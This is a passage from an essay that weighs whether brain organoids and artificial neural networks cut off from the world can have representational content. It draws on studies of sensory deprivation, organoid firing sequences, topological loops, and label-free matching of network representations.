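Other evidence makes the role of experience less clear. According to *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred to look at them, whereas the deprived monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues studied did not. Differences in species or testing methods could explain the conflicting results. An inherited tendency to look at faces also wouldn't require a face patch, since a crude template elsewhere in the brain could be enough to direct the eyes.

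In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, people blind from birth explored 3D-printed faces with their hands. A brain area that responds to seen faces in sighted people responded selectively to these touched faces, so it doesn't need vision to develop this selectivity. But blind people still have experience of faces, because they can touch their own and other people's.

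The monkeys were otherwise ordinary conscious animals, so the experiment can't show whether a mind needs input to have experiences at all. It also doesn't show exactly how a face looked to them. Their cortex still responded to faces, though less than to hands or objects, and they presumably saw the shapes and shading that make up a face. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review of this work, reports that their face regions never reached normal strength, even after they had lived with faces. Connecting an organoid to a camera late in its development might likewise fail to give it the structure that early input would have produced.

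### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

The deprived monkeys' visual cortex received no images of one kind but was still connected to the eyes. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur (2000) tested what happens when a cortical area receives signals from the wrong sense. In newborn ferrets, they removed some of the optic fibres' usual targets on one side of the brain and cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex on that side received signals about light.

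Earlier work had found that this cortex develops a map of the visual field and cells that respond to visual features much as cells in the visual cortex do. To test the animals' behavior, the researchers trained ferrets to go to one spout for a reward after a light and to another after a sound, presenting the lights where the normal side of the brain could see them. When the researchers then presented lights where only the rewired side could see them, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for lights. The ferrets could also tell apart patterns of stripes using the rewired pathway, although the stripes had to be coarser than those a normal ferret can distinguish.

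This is why Hurley and Noë count the ferrets as a probable case of deference, in which cortex takes on the character of its new input. If the flashes had seemed like sounds, it would be strange for the ferrets to choose the spout for lights. But the choice shows only that they grouped these flashes with the lights they had learned about. They might have done so because of where the flashes came from, for example, even if the flashes didn't look to them the way lights normally do.

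The auditory cortex of a newborn ferret is not yet committed to processing sound. Like the Braille studies, this finding is a reason not to infer what kind of experience an organoid might have from the genetic markers in its tissue.

### Brains that assemble without transmitter release

The ferrets' cortex received unusual input but was still active. In *Synaptic assembly of the brain in the absence of neurotransmitter secretion* (2000), Matthijs Verhage and colleagues bred mice without Munc18-1, a protein neurons need to release their chemical transmitters. Synapses in these mice could not release transmitter at any point in development, which removed nearly all communication between neurons.

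Without synaptic transmission, the mice's brains still formed normal layers, fibre pathways and synapses. After assembly, neurons began to die across much of the brain, and the mice could not survive after birth. Much of the brain's anatomy can therefore form without sensory input or synaptic transmission, but the brain seems to need transmission to maintain it. The researchers mainly examined anatomy, so they couldn't establish whether the connections were precise enough to form, say, an accurate map of the body.

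These mice also show why inferring experience from anatomy is risky. A brain can look normal under a microscope, but if its neurons can't signal across their synapses, it is a poor candidate for consciousness on almost any theory.

A later experiment tested function as well as anatomy. *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states* (Van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers used a drug to silence the whole central nervous system of zebrafish larvae while they developed. Afterwards, an eye-movement behaviour was unchanged. The larvae therefore had a working connection between sensing and moving before they had used it.

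This finding bears on the view that a representation needs a consumer, meaning something that uses it. In the larvae, growth alone seems to have produced both the sensory signals and the circuits that use them, so a system could have a use for its internal states without ever having used them. But the zebrafish also grew a body with eyes and muscles, and the researchers could find out what the circuit was for by watching the fish. An organoid that grows only cortical tissue has no body to move and no behavior to observe.

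### How far an organoid develops by itself

The comparison between organoids and preterm infants comes largely from a 2019 study by Cleber Trujillo and colleagues. Lavazza (2021), in *'Consciousnessoids'*, writes that the organoids in that study developed regular electrical rhythms by ten months. Trujillo's team trained a computer model on features of brain recordings from preterm infants of 24 to 38 weeks, and the model could then predict the organoids' ages from their electrical activity.

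Lavazza takes this to mean the software found no significant difference between the two sets of patterns. That seems too strong, because the model could succeed if a few features, such as the length of the pauses between bursts, changed in the same way as the organoids and infants grew older. The recordings are also of different kinds, because electrodes on an infant's scalp pick up the combined activity of large areas of the brain. Lavazza does stress that similar activity doesn't show that an organoid has the subjective states an infant may have, such as pain.

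Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard has kept some brain organoids alive for over five years (Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues, *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years*, 2026). According to NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026), the cells showed signs of the development that normally follows birth, on roughly the same schedule as a child's brain. The researchers also estimated the organoids' ages from chemical marks on their DNA, and the estimates matched the organoids' actual time in the dish.

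The team then mixed precursor cells from nine-month-old organoids with others from 15-day-old organoids. The older cells skipped early stages and within two weeks produced cell types that normally appear after about two months. So some kind of cellular clock keeps running without a body or sensory input.

The oldest organoids weren't the most active, so having cells that resemble a young child's doesn't necessarily make an organoid a much better candidate for experiences like a child's. The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that neuronal signals began to decline at around one year. The researchers grew a separate set in a modified fluid that supported stronger activity, and these still fired in bursts after two years. The neuroscientist Alysson Muotri, who wasn't involved in the research, also points out that a gene's activity doesn't always indicate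 how much protein a cell makes.

The clock uses marks on the DNA to measure how mature the cells are. In a child's cortex, years of seeing and moving have also strengthened some connections and removed others, and the marks can't show whether an organoid's connections are similar. The study is good evidence that cells can reach a later stage of development without sensory input, but it provides little evidence about whether the circuits they form are suited to experiencing a colour rather than a sound.

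### Firing in a fixed order

Recordings of individual neurons are more informative about circuits. Van der Molen and colleagues placed organoids on chips with 26,400 recording sites and could use about a thousand of them at once. The neurons were fairly quiet for up to several seconds, then many fired together in a burst lasting a few hundred milliseconds.

Within a burst, some neurons reliably fired before others. On average, 28% of the neurons in the human organoids fired at least twice in every burst, and the researchers called these the "backbone". In one three-minute recording with 46 bursts, the backbone neurons fired in largely the same order each time. The early ones fired at very consistent times, and the timing of the later ones varied more.

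A fixed order could be a by-product of how often each neuron fires. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the spikes while preserving each neuron's average firing rate and the activity of the whole population. The sequences disappeared. They also disappeared when a drug blocked excitatory signals between neurons. When another drug blocked inhibitory signals, bursts became more frequent and more neurons joined the backbone. The sequences therefore depend on how the neurons affect one another.

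The team compared the organoids with slices of cortex from young mice and with dissociated cultures, which researchers make by separating the neurons of a mouse's cortex and regrowing them in a flat layer.

| Tissue | Number recorded | Sensory history | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human organoids | 8 | None | Yes |
| Mouse organoids | 9 | None | Yes |
| Slices of young mouse cortex | 6, from 3 mice | Some, before removal | Yes, but less regular |
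| Dissociated mouse neurons | 8 | Little or none | No |

The cultures also fired in bursts, but their neurons fired together around the burst's peak instead of in sequence. Neither the organoids nor the cultures received sensory input, so its absence can't explain the difference. Van der Molen and colleagues conclude that the sequences depend on an architecture that tissue builds as it develops in three dimensions. The comparison supports this, but it can't separate the effect of three-dimensional growth from that of taking the tissue apart.

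The slices are weaker evidence than the organoids that no experience is needed. The example shown in the paper came from a 13-day-old mouse. By that age, mice have begun to explore with their whiskers, and the slices came from the part of the cortex that processes touch. The slices mainly show that similar sequences occur in a developing brain.

The researchers suggest that such sequences could act as an internal frame of reference that the senses and movement later calibrate. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* connects earlier organoid recordings with a similar idea from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who thinks the brain starts with its own organised activity instead of having its circuits built by sensation. Tal Sharf, the organoid study's senior author, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains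 are preconfigured with instructions* that the circuits "could serve as a basis for constructing a representation of the world around us".

Some support comes from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. Before a rodent explores a new track, cells there may already fire in the order they will follow when it runs along the track. Researchers call this preplay. Van der Molen and colleagues mention evidence that in the third week after birth, such sequences already resemble those of later navigation, and that further experience during that week doesn't improve them.

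Preplay makes it plausible that a sequence exists before it becomes useful. But the sequence might not represent anything yet, because if the rodent had entered a different track, the same sequence might have come to represent places on that one. Someone who thinks content depends on use or individual history would say that the sequence represented neither track beforehand. Sharf's wording fits this view, since a basis for constructing a representation need not already be a representation.

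An internalist can instead argue that if a fixed order of activity corresponds to some feature of experience, such as a feeling of one thing following another, it does so whether or not the tissue is ever connected to a world. The study can't test this, because it recorded only when neurons fired, and the same kind of ordered firing occurs in slices of mouse cortex that few people would consider conscious.

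### Loops in the activity

A sequence orders neurons in time. In *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity*, Bodnia, Basart and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of structure, closer to the rings of hues or directions that structuralists discuss. They analysed six recordings from human organoids and twelve from mouse organoids, with 25 to 197 neurons in each recording.

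They used persistent homology, a mathematical method for finding holes in data. It treats each neuron as a point, and two points are close if their neurons tend to fire at the same time. The method first links only the most strongly correlated pairs, then gradually adds weaker ones. When three neurons are all linked to one another, it fills in the triangle between them. A loop is a closed chain of links around a hole that these triangles don't fill.

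Suppose, for example, that six neurons form a ring. The correlation is 0.8 between neighbours, 0.5 between neurons two places apart and 0.2 between opposite neurons:

| Weakest correlation that counts as a link | Links | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | An open loop |
| 0.5 | 12 | Triangles fill the loop |
| 0.2 | 15 | Every neuron is linked to every other |

The loop appears at 0.8 and disappears at 0.5. If the same neurons formed a line, with correlations that fell steadily with distance along it, no loop would appear.

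Loops can also arise by chance, especially in tissue whose neurons fire in bursts. To allow for this, Bodnia and colleagues made 100 shuffled versions of each recording. If neuron A fires in one millisecond and neuron B in another, a swap makes B fire in the first and A in the second. Many such swaps change which neurons fire together, but preserve the number of spikes from each neuron and the total number of spikes in each millisecond.

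In 14 of the 18 recordings, the real data contained significantly more loop structure than the shuffled versions. Two of the four recordings that failed this test were the smallest, with 25 and 28 neurons. The other two had 120 and 122 neurons but lasted only three minutes, and their shuffled versions also contained loops. In most of the longer recordings, the shuffled versions contained almost none, so even a small amount in the real data was enough to pass. One recording passed with about a two-hundredth of the loop structure in the richest one.

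The researchers then removed 10% of the neurons from the data and repeated the analysis. When they chose the neurons at random, a median of 94% of the loop structure remained, but when they chose from the neurons that formed the loops, only 71% did. Removing loop-forming neurons also usually changed the loops more than removing other neurons with similarly strong correlations. This suggests that the loops depend on particular groups of neurons. But the researchers removed the neurons only from the data, so we don't know how the living tissue would have behaved without them.

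The position of the electrodes doesn't seem to explain the loops either. In four of the five recordings where the researchers could check, the neurons that formed the loops were spread across the chip about as widely as randomly chosen ones. The fifth had too few of these neurons for a clear answer.

So isolated tissue can develop organised patterns of activity that firing rates and bursts don't explain. But these loops are made of neurons, whereas the ring that made hues and musical notes hard to tell apart was made of six states of a whole system. A loop of neurons can go with a circle of states. If each neuron has its own preferred direction, for example, activity can move around the loop as the direction changes. But neurons can also form a loop of correlations without the tissue ever passing through a matching circle of states, and the analysis doesn't show whether this tissue passes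 through one.

A code for a single circular quantity should also, ideally, produce one dominant loop. In the largest recording, the number of loops peaked when about the strongest 1.6% of pairs were linked. At most three remained after 10% were linked, though a few lasted until about 60%. This structure is real, but it doesn't clearly represent a circular quantity such as direction or hue.

### Why a loop is not yet a direction or a hue

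Even if a future recording showed the tissue's activity moving around one clear ring, researchers would still need a reason to say that the ring represents directions rather than hues.

In animals, researchers work out what neural activity represents by comparing it with something else. Certain neurons in a mouse's brain fire most when its head points in a particular direction. Researchers discovered this by tracking the head while recording the neurons, which also lets them match each part of the ring formed by the neurons' activity to a direction. Brouwer and Heeger could likewise identify the ring in V4 as one of hues because they knew which colour each person was looking at.

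Adrien Peyrache and colleagues (2015), in *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense*, found that the direction neurons of mice stay coordinated during sleep. In REM sleep, their activity drifts around the ring much as it does when the mouse is awake and turning its head. Researchers can reasonably describe this as a changing internal sense of direction even though the head is still, but only because they have already matched the ring with the movements of that head. They cannot make this match for an organoid, which has never had a head.

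Mathematicians can sometimes find structure in neural activity without knowing what it represents. Bodnia and colleagues mention work that found geometric organisation in the correlations among cells in the hippocampus without assuming which place each cell preferred. But researchers linked this organisation to space because they already knew that these were place cells, which fire when an animal is in a certain location. An organoid has no behaviour or stimulus to compare the structure with.

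On theories that tie content to use or to individual history, the loop is not about a direction, because the relations that would have made it about one never existed. If natural selection alone can give a state its content, the tissue might have inherited a direction circuit, but researchers would need more than a loop to identify it. An internalist can say that the loop contributes to the character of an experience whether or not anyone can label it.

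Even an internalist would need to know more than the recordings show. Bodnia and colleagues point out that two neurons' activity can be correlated without the neurons being connected, since both may be responding to a third. To apply integrated information theory, an internalist would also need to know how the cells would behave in states that never occurred during the recording. Applying a theory that requires a consumer would take evidence that other cells respond differently depending on where in the loop the activity is. Neither the organoid study of sequences nor the study of loops tested this.

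Stimulating the tissue could help answer these causal questions. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) sent electrical pulses into three organoids through a line of electrodes, ten times per session, 30 seconds apart. They had expected to trace how activity spread through the network, but each pulse set off a burst in which near and distant neurons fired almost simultaneously.

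The response also changed with repetition. On the seventh day, two organoids that had already had several sessions responded over only about 10% of the array, while one receiving its first pulses responded over about 93%. This is only preliminary evidence that the tissue keeps some trace of earlier stimulation, because there was a single organoid for comparison. Each organoid received its pulses through the same line of electrodes every time, so the experiment couldn't show whether different stimuli would lead to different states.

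A better experiment might find that one pulse regularly moved the activity to one part of a loop and another pulse moved it to the opposite part. Researchers could then say that each state indicates the pulse that produces it. But the pulses would be the organoid's first contact with anything outside itself, so the result wouldn't show what, if anything, the loop had been about before.

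## Experiments that read content from the wiring of artificial networks

Researchers who record from an organoid see when its neurons fire, but not how the neurons are connected or what they would do in other states. With an artificial network, engineers can read every connection strength, repeat the training a thousand times and keep a record of all the data. They can therefore test whether someone who saw only the connections could work out what the network's states are about.

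### Digits with the labels removed

Lässig (2025) argues in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* that if brain states alone determine experience, they must represent their contents unambiguously. A string of bits has no single meaning on its own, because one program can open it as a picture and another can play it as music. But a brain state that is an experience of a red square can't also be an experience of a green triangle for someone with a different decoder.

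Lässig measures ambiguity as H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I once the representation R is known. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The ambiguity is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, if a neuron is equally likely to stand for any of ten digits, and zero if it can stand for only one.

The experiment used small networks that recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. Each network had 784 input neurons, one for each pixel, then two layers of 50 neurons and ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig made 1,000 networks with only their random starting connections, 1,000 with standard training, and 1,000 trained with "dropout", which switches off a random 20% of the middle neurons at each step. The two trained kinds recognised digits almost equally well.

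Lässig then shuffled the output neurons and tried to recover which one stood for which digit. Each has 50 incoming connections, and two neurons count as similar if their connection strengths are in similar proportions. Comparing every pair gives a table of similarities among the ten neurons. Lässig averaged the tables of five networks whose neurons were in a known order and used the result as a reference. For each of ten other networks, a computer tried all 3,628,800 possible orders and, without using any images, picked the one whose table was closest to the reference.

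The 784 input neurons can be ordered in too many ways to test them all, so Lässig trained a separate decoder network to estimate how far each neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image. In the table below, R² is the share of the variation in distance that the estimates explain.

| Training | Output neurons matched to the right digit | R² for an input neuron's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
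| With dropout | 100% | 0.695 |
| Standard | 38% | 0.844 |
| None | 12% (chance is 10%) | About 0 |

Lässig suggests that dropout helps with the digits because it stops the network from relying on single neurons. Output neurons for digits that look alike then have to share features, which makes the pattern of similarities more distinctive. With standard training, the correct order was only slightly closer to the reference than many wrong ones. It is unclear why standard training did better for the input neurons.

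A trained decoder also identified the digits, though less accurately. It was right 75% of the time for dropout networks, 25% for standard ones and 10% for untrained ones. It did much worse when it received only the target neuron's similarities to the other nine neurons, without the similarities among those nine. So a neuron's identity depends on the whole pattern of similarities, as structuralists would expect. Matching also worked well when the reference and test networks had middle layers of different sizes.

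For input neurons, the decoder estimates only a pixel's distance from the centre of the image, so it doesn't distinguish left from right. Pixels near the edge are also almost always blank, so the decoder may mainly detect how often a pixel contains ink rather than its position.

### Why two neurons are not enough

Lässig repeated the matching with only some of the dropout networks' output neurons. Accuracy was ten times the chance level with all ten neurons, fell towards chance as the number decreased, and was exactly 50% with two.

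Two neurons have only one similarity between them, which isn't enough to tell which neuron is which. Suppose the neurons for 3 and 8 have a reference similarity of 0.5, and two unlabelled neurons, A and B, also have a similarity of 0.5. Labelling A as 3 and B as 8 fits perfectly, but so does the reverse, because A is as similar to B as B is to A.

A third neuron can break the tie. Suppose the neuron for 1 has a similarity of 0.1 to the neuron for 3 and 0.2 to the neuron for 8. If a third unlabelled neuron, C, has a similarity of 0.2 to A and 0.1 to B, the only perfect fit is A as 8, B as 3 and C as 1. If both of C's similarities were 0.15, A and B would again be interchangeable. Identifying the neurons therefore depends on the pattern of similarities being asymmetric, and larger patterns have more ways to be asymmetric.

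Lässig also used the accuracies to calculate a lower bound on how much the wiring reduces ambiguity. With standard training, the matching is right 38.3% of the time. Someone who uses it is left with two kinds of uncertainty:

- Whether the match is right. With probabilities of 0.383 and 0.617, this is 0.960 bits.
- Which digit is correct if the match is wrong. Nine digits remain, so this is at most log₂ 9, or 3.170 bits. It arises 61.7% of the time, so it adds at most 1.956 bits.

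The total is at most 2.916 bits, compared with 3.322 bits before the matching. The reduction is therefore at least

1 − (0.960 + 1.956) / 3.322 = 0.122,

or about 12%. The true reduction may be larger, because the calculation assumes that a wrong match leaves all nine other digits equally likely. If the method tends to confuse 4 with 9, for example, even its mistakes are informative. For dropout networks the reduction is 1, the maximum, although this rests on only ten test networks. For untrained networks it is 0.001.

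### Where the names come from

Lässig considers the objection that the matching is itself an external decoder, like a program that opens a file, and replies that a file format is an arbitrary convention, whereas the matching finds a pattern that was already in the networks and recurs across different designs. This seems right about the pattern. The similarities are real features of the connections, so the method avoids Newman's objection that anything can be given any structure by choosing a suitable relation. But the names of the digits come from the five reference networks, whose output neurons Lässig could label because people had labelled the training images.

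Researchers also have to give the method the possible answers in advance. It always picks the best of the 3,628,800 orders, even if none is good. On a network that recognises ten kinds of clothing, it would still label one neuron as 3 and another as 8. A separate decoder could tell digit networks from clothing networks with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones, but it only had to choose between two known collections.

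Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure H(I|R,C), where the context C includes the type of data and what the decoder is meant to find. Lässig regards this as a practical limit and suggests that a universal decoder might learn to infer the context from the structure. But such a decoder would have to learn from many networks whose training was already known, and no such labelled examples exist for organoids.

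Scrambling the images would show how much the context contributes. These networks' design does not record which pixels are neighbours. If the pixels of every image were rearranged in the same way before training, the digits would look like static to us. But if the starting connections were rearranged to match, training would produce exactly the same output neurons. The method would still find the "3", although the network had never received anything shaped like a 3.

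Each input could measure the loudness of one of 784 tones instead of the brightness of a pixel, and a set of sounds could contain exactly the same numbers as the images. The network would then be identical, but the neuron labelled "3" would respond to a family of chords. We can use its similarities to the other neurons to identify it among ten digits or among ten families of chords, but not to tell which set it belongs to. The ring that could represent hues or musical notes has the same problem, but the pattern here is asymmetric and comes from a real network.

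A structuralist could reply that the network does have a definite content, which is whatever digits and chords with the same numbers have in common. That content would be unambiguous in Lässig's sense, but it wouldn't be the content of seeing a 3.

The chance result for untrained networks shows that they contain no information about digits. Their output neurons have random connections, so nothing makes one of them more suitable for 3 than for 8. The result doesn't rule out other content, because the method tested only for digits. Each untrained network has its own pattern of similarities, and an internalist could say that this pattern gives it a content that nobody has a name for.

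### Aligning models without paired examples

Lässig's reference and test networks learned from the same images. Other researchers have tried to match models with much less in common. These models turn each image or sentence into a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a position in a space. Similar items usually end up close together, but each model has its own coordinates. Engineers normally connect two models by giving both the same items, or by pairing images with captions. Without such pairs, they have to rely on the shapes of the two spaces.

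Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models of text. Their system, vec2vec, learned from a million passages in one model and a million different passages in the other. To test it, they translated the position of a new passage from one space to the other and checked which of 8,192 candidates was closest. Across 20 combinations of text models, the right passage was closest 82% to 100% of the time. The training is unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. They assumed that the unknown positions came from text in a known language.

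Matching images with words is harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, began with ten categories, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes. A vision model puts cats closer to dogs than to aeroplanes, and so does a language model. The researchers searched for the pairing of image categories with words that best preserved all the distances. With the best vision model, they matched 80% of the categories in one collection and all ten in another. They point out that symmetric patterns can have several equally good matches, and that concepts such as freedom of speech may have no counterpart among images.

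*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that can match individual images and captions, though only roughly. The score is the fraction of captions that rank above an image's true caption, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average over 21 combinations of vision and language models was 0.154. When the images and captions came from different collections, it was 0.236, so the method doesn't need the two collections to contain matching pairs. By comparison, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs scored 0.0006.

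Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, made the matching more reliable by combining models. They gave the same images to seven versions of vision models and the same texts to three language models, then matched the combined image space to the combined text space. Matching the models one pair at a time had failed in 68 of 105 cases, while the combined method failed in none and reduced the average error from 0.146 to 0.010.

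These methods do without pairs, but they still need a world that both models have learned about. Cats resemble dogs more than aeroplanes, both in photographs and in what people write. There is also less agreement than the results may suggest about how much structure the models share:

- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that common measures overstate similarity for large models. After correcting for this, they found good evidence that more capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but little evidence that they converge on the overall shape of the space.
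- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself may remove real convergence in the overall shape.
- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to one another than trained ones, with scores of 0.864 and 0.612. Models can therefore resemble each other because of a shared design.

This last result is relevant to organoids, since two of them might have similar patterns of activity because they grew from the same kind of genome, even though neither has taken in anything about a world. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) also acknowledges that researchers can't yet fully separate the effects of a shared world from those of shared data in large models.

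### Without a shared world

If someone used one of these methods to match an organoid's patterns of activity with a language model, the search would produce a match, but there is no reason to expect it to be meaningful. Lässig's method would likewise put digit labels on a clothing network. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) explains that there may be infinitely many ways to map one collection onto another so that their overall distributions agree. A system could match the distributions of handwritten and printed digits perfectly and still turn a handwritten 7 into a printed 2.

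Yin and colleagues found that this can happen with real data. Their method did no better than chance at matching medical scans with their descriptions and molecules with texts about them, with errors of 0.51 and 0.52. When they fitted a map using the true pairs, the errors were only 0.15 and 0.056, so a good map existed. But the wrong maps scored better than the true ones on their search criterion, so the maps with the closer structural fit, at least by this measure, were worse at matching items by what they were about.

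Researchers can sometimes detect a failed match. Yin and colleagues compared the matches from one pair of models with those from other pairs. For the scans and molecules, the agreement was close to random, which correctly suggested that the matching had failed. A similar check might show that a match between an organoid and a language model is unreliable, but it wouldn't show whether the organoid's states had some other content or none. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet reliably determine from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

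Even successful alignment raises a difficulty for the view that structure alone determines what an experience is like. If a model of images and a model of text have matching structures, we may be able to tell from the structure that a state concerns cats, but not whether it corresponds to seeing a cat or reading about one. A structuralist can reply, as with the ring of hues, that a fuller structure would distinguish the two, and the match between these models is in fact only rough.

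*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that, without some account of what gives a state its content, apparent alignment might reflect accidental correlations. It recommends looking at what representations do within the whole system, which is close to Croxford and Bayne's demand for a consumer. The successful matches are too accurate to be accidents. Between text models, vec2vec usually picks the right passage from thousands. Between images and captions, the method of Yin and colleagues ranks the true caption above about 99% of the others on average, though usually not first. This accuracy shows that the two models carry corresponding information, but it doesn't by itself show that either model represents cats, let alone experiences them.

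### Four networks with different pasts

The four networks below differ in what shaped their connections. Integrated information theory implies that their experience, if any, would be much alike on ordinary computers, because it ties experience to the hardware, but most other theories don't imply this.

| Network | What shaped its connections | What experiments find | How researchers identify the content |
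|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Random numbers and a designer's layout | Responses that partly preserve similarities among the images shown | From the experimenters' images |
| Trained on noise or abstract rules | Random targets, or an artificial system | Orderly connections, or states that track the artificial system | Not at all for noise; from the rules otherwise |
| Trained by self-play | The rules of a game and the network's own moves | States that correspond to features of the game | From concepts that players already have |
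| Trained on world data, then sealed | Images or text from the world | Structure that researchers can match to digits or other categories | From similar networks with known labels |

**Untrained networks.** In 2021, Se-Bum Paik's group in South Korea reported that some units in untrained image networks respond selectively to faces, and others to particular numbers of dots. The researchers found these units by showing the networks images of faces and dots, and nothing would have distinguished the units without those images. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed that a network can have fairly specific content before it learns anything.

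*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already given a reason for caution about the number units. It found that 12.8% of the units in one layer of an untrained network passed a test for number selectivity, compared with 9.6% in a network trained to recognise objects. But the untrained units showed monkey-like preferences only when the test used too few images. With a small set of images, any unit with random connections will respond most to one of the numbers, and some units will do so strongly enough to pass.

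Later work helps explain why untrained networks can appear to contain knowledge. In a 2025 study, Schnaus and colleagues mismatched images and captions to different degrees and found that the greater the mismatch, the less the image space resembled the text space. This happened with trained vision networks, untrained ones and even raw pixel values. Photographs of animals, for instance, often have green backgrounds, so they are already somewhat similar before any network processes them. The researchers found that untrained networks roughly preserve the distances between images, so most of the structure came from the photographs.

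A sealed, untrained network receives no photographs, so it has no such structure to pass on. It does have a layout, which in image networks often reflects the designer's knowledge that neighbouring pixels are related. On a theory that allows designers to give a system its functions, this layout might count as a small amount of inherited content, about position rather than faces.

**Networks trained on noise or abstract rules.** Training can organise a network's connections without teaching it about anything. *Target noise* (2026) describes training a network to produce images of random noise before giving it a real task. This gives the connections a more structured starting point than random numbers would. In a sealed network, this structure would have nothing to represent except the noise, though someone who found it might assume it represented something else.

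It matters which part of the training is random. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained networks on natural images with random labels, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". The networks' connections still came to align with the main ways the images varied, and many of the networks then learned new tasks faster. Such a network has had indirect contact with the world through the images. If the images were also pure noise, with every pixel varying independently, they would have no main patterns of variation for the connections to align with.

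Abstract rules can provide more structure than noise. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or the shape of the board. They could then read the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes models that learned different sets of tasks about the same artificial world and developed matching representations. So two models can represent the same world even when it isn't the physical one. But researchers could recognise these structures only because they already knew the board or the artificial world.

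A program that learns a game through self-play needs no record of human games, because its data come from the rules and its own moves. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero, which had learned chess this way, and found that they could predict many human chess concepts, including threats to the king, from its internal activity. People chose which concepts to look for, so the study can't show how much of the network's internal structure has no human name.

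Among systems that receive no data from outside, a chess program of this kind has perhaps the best claim to content. Some theories require that an internal state have a use, and a state that registers a threat has one because it affects which move the program makes. The state can also be wrong, and training corrects it when it leads to losses. But its content concerns only the game. Nothing in the network connects its "knight" to horses or carved pieces of wood, and nothing suggests that the knight would look like anything to the program.

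The rules may also leave some of the content undetermined. Go starts on an empty square board, and rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the rules. So the rules can determine that a state concerns a corner, but not that it concerns the upper left corner rather than the lower right. A particular network may treat its corners slightly differently because of accidents in training, but an observer couldn't use those differences to tell which corner was which.

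**Networks trained on the world and then sealed.** Lässig's networks effectively belong in this category. The matching used only their stored connections, so cutting off their input wouldn't change the result. A sealed network is like a brain that lost its senses in adulthood, in that it keeps the structure its past produced. On Dretske's theory, it can also keep the functions that training gave it.

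We can't learn from the experiment whether the content comes from the network's structure or its past. If chance produced an exact copy of one of the dropout networks, as in the Swampman story, Lässig's method would label the copy's output neurons just as accurately, because it uses only the connections. In practice, such a structure would be excellent evidence that someone had trained the network on digits, or at least on data with the same pattern, since it is extremely unlikely to arise by chance.
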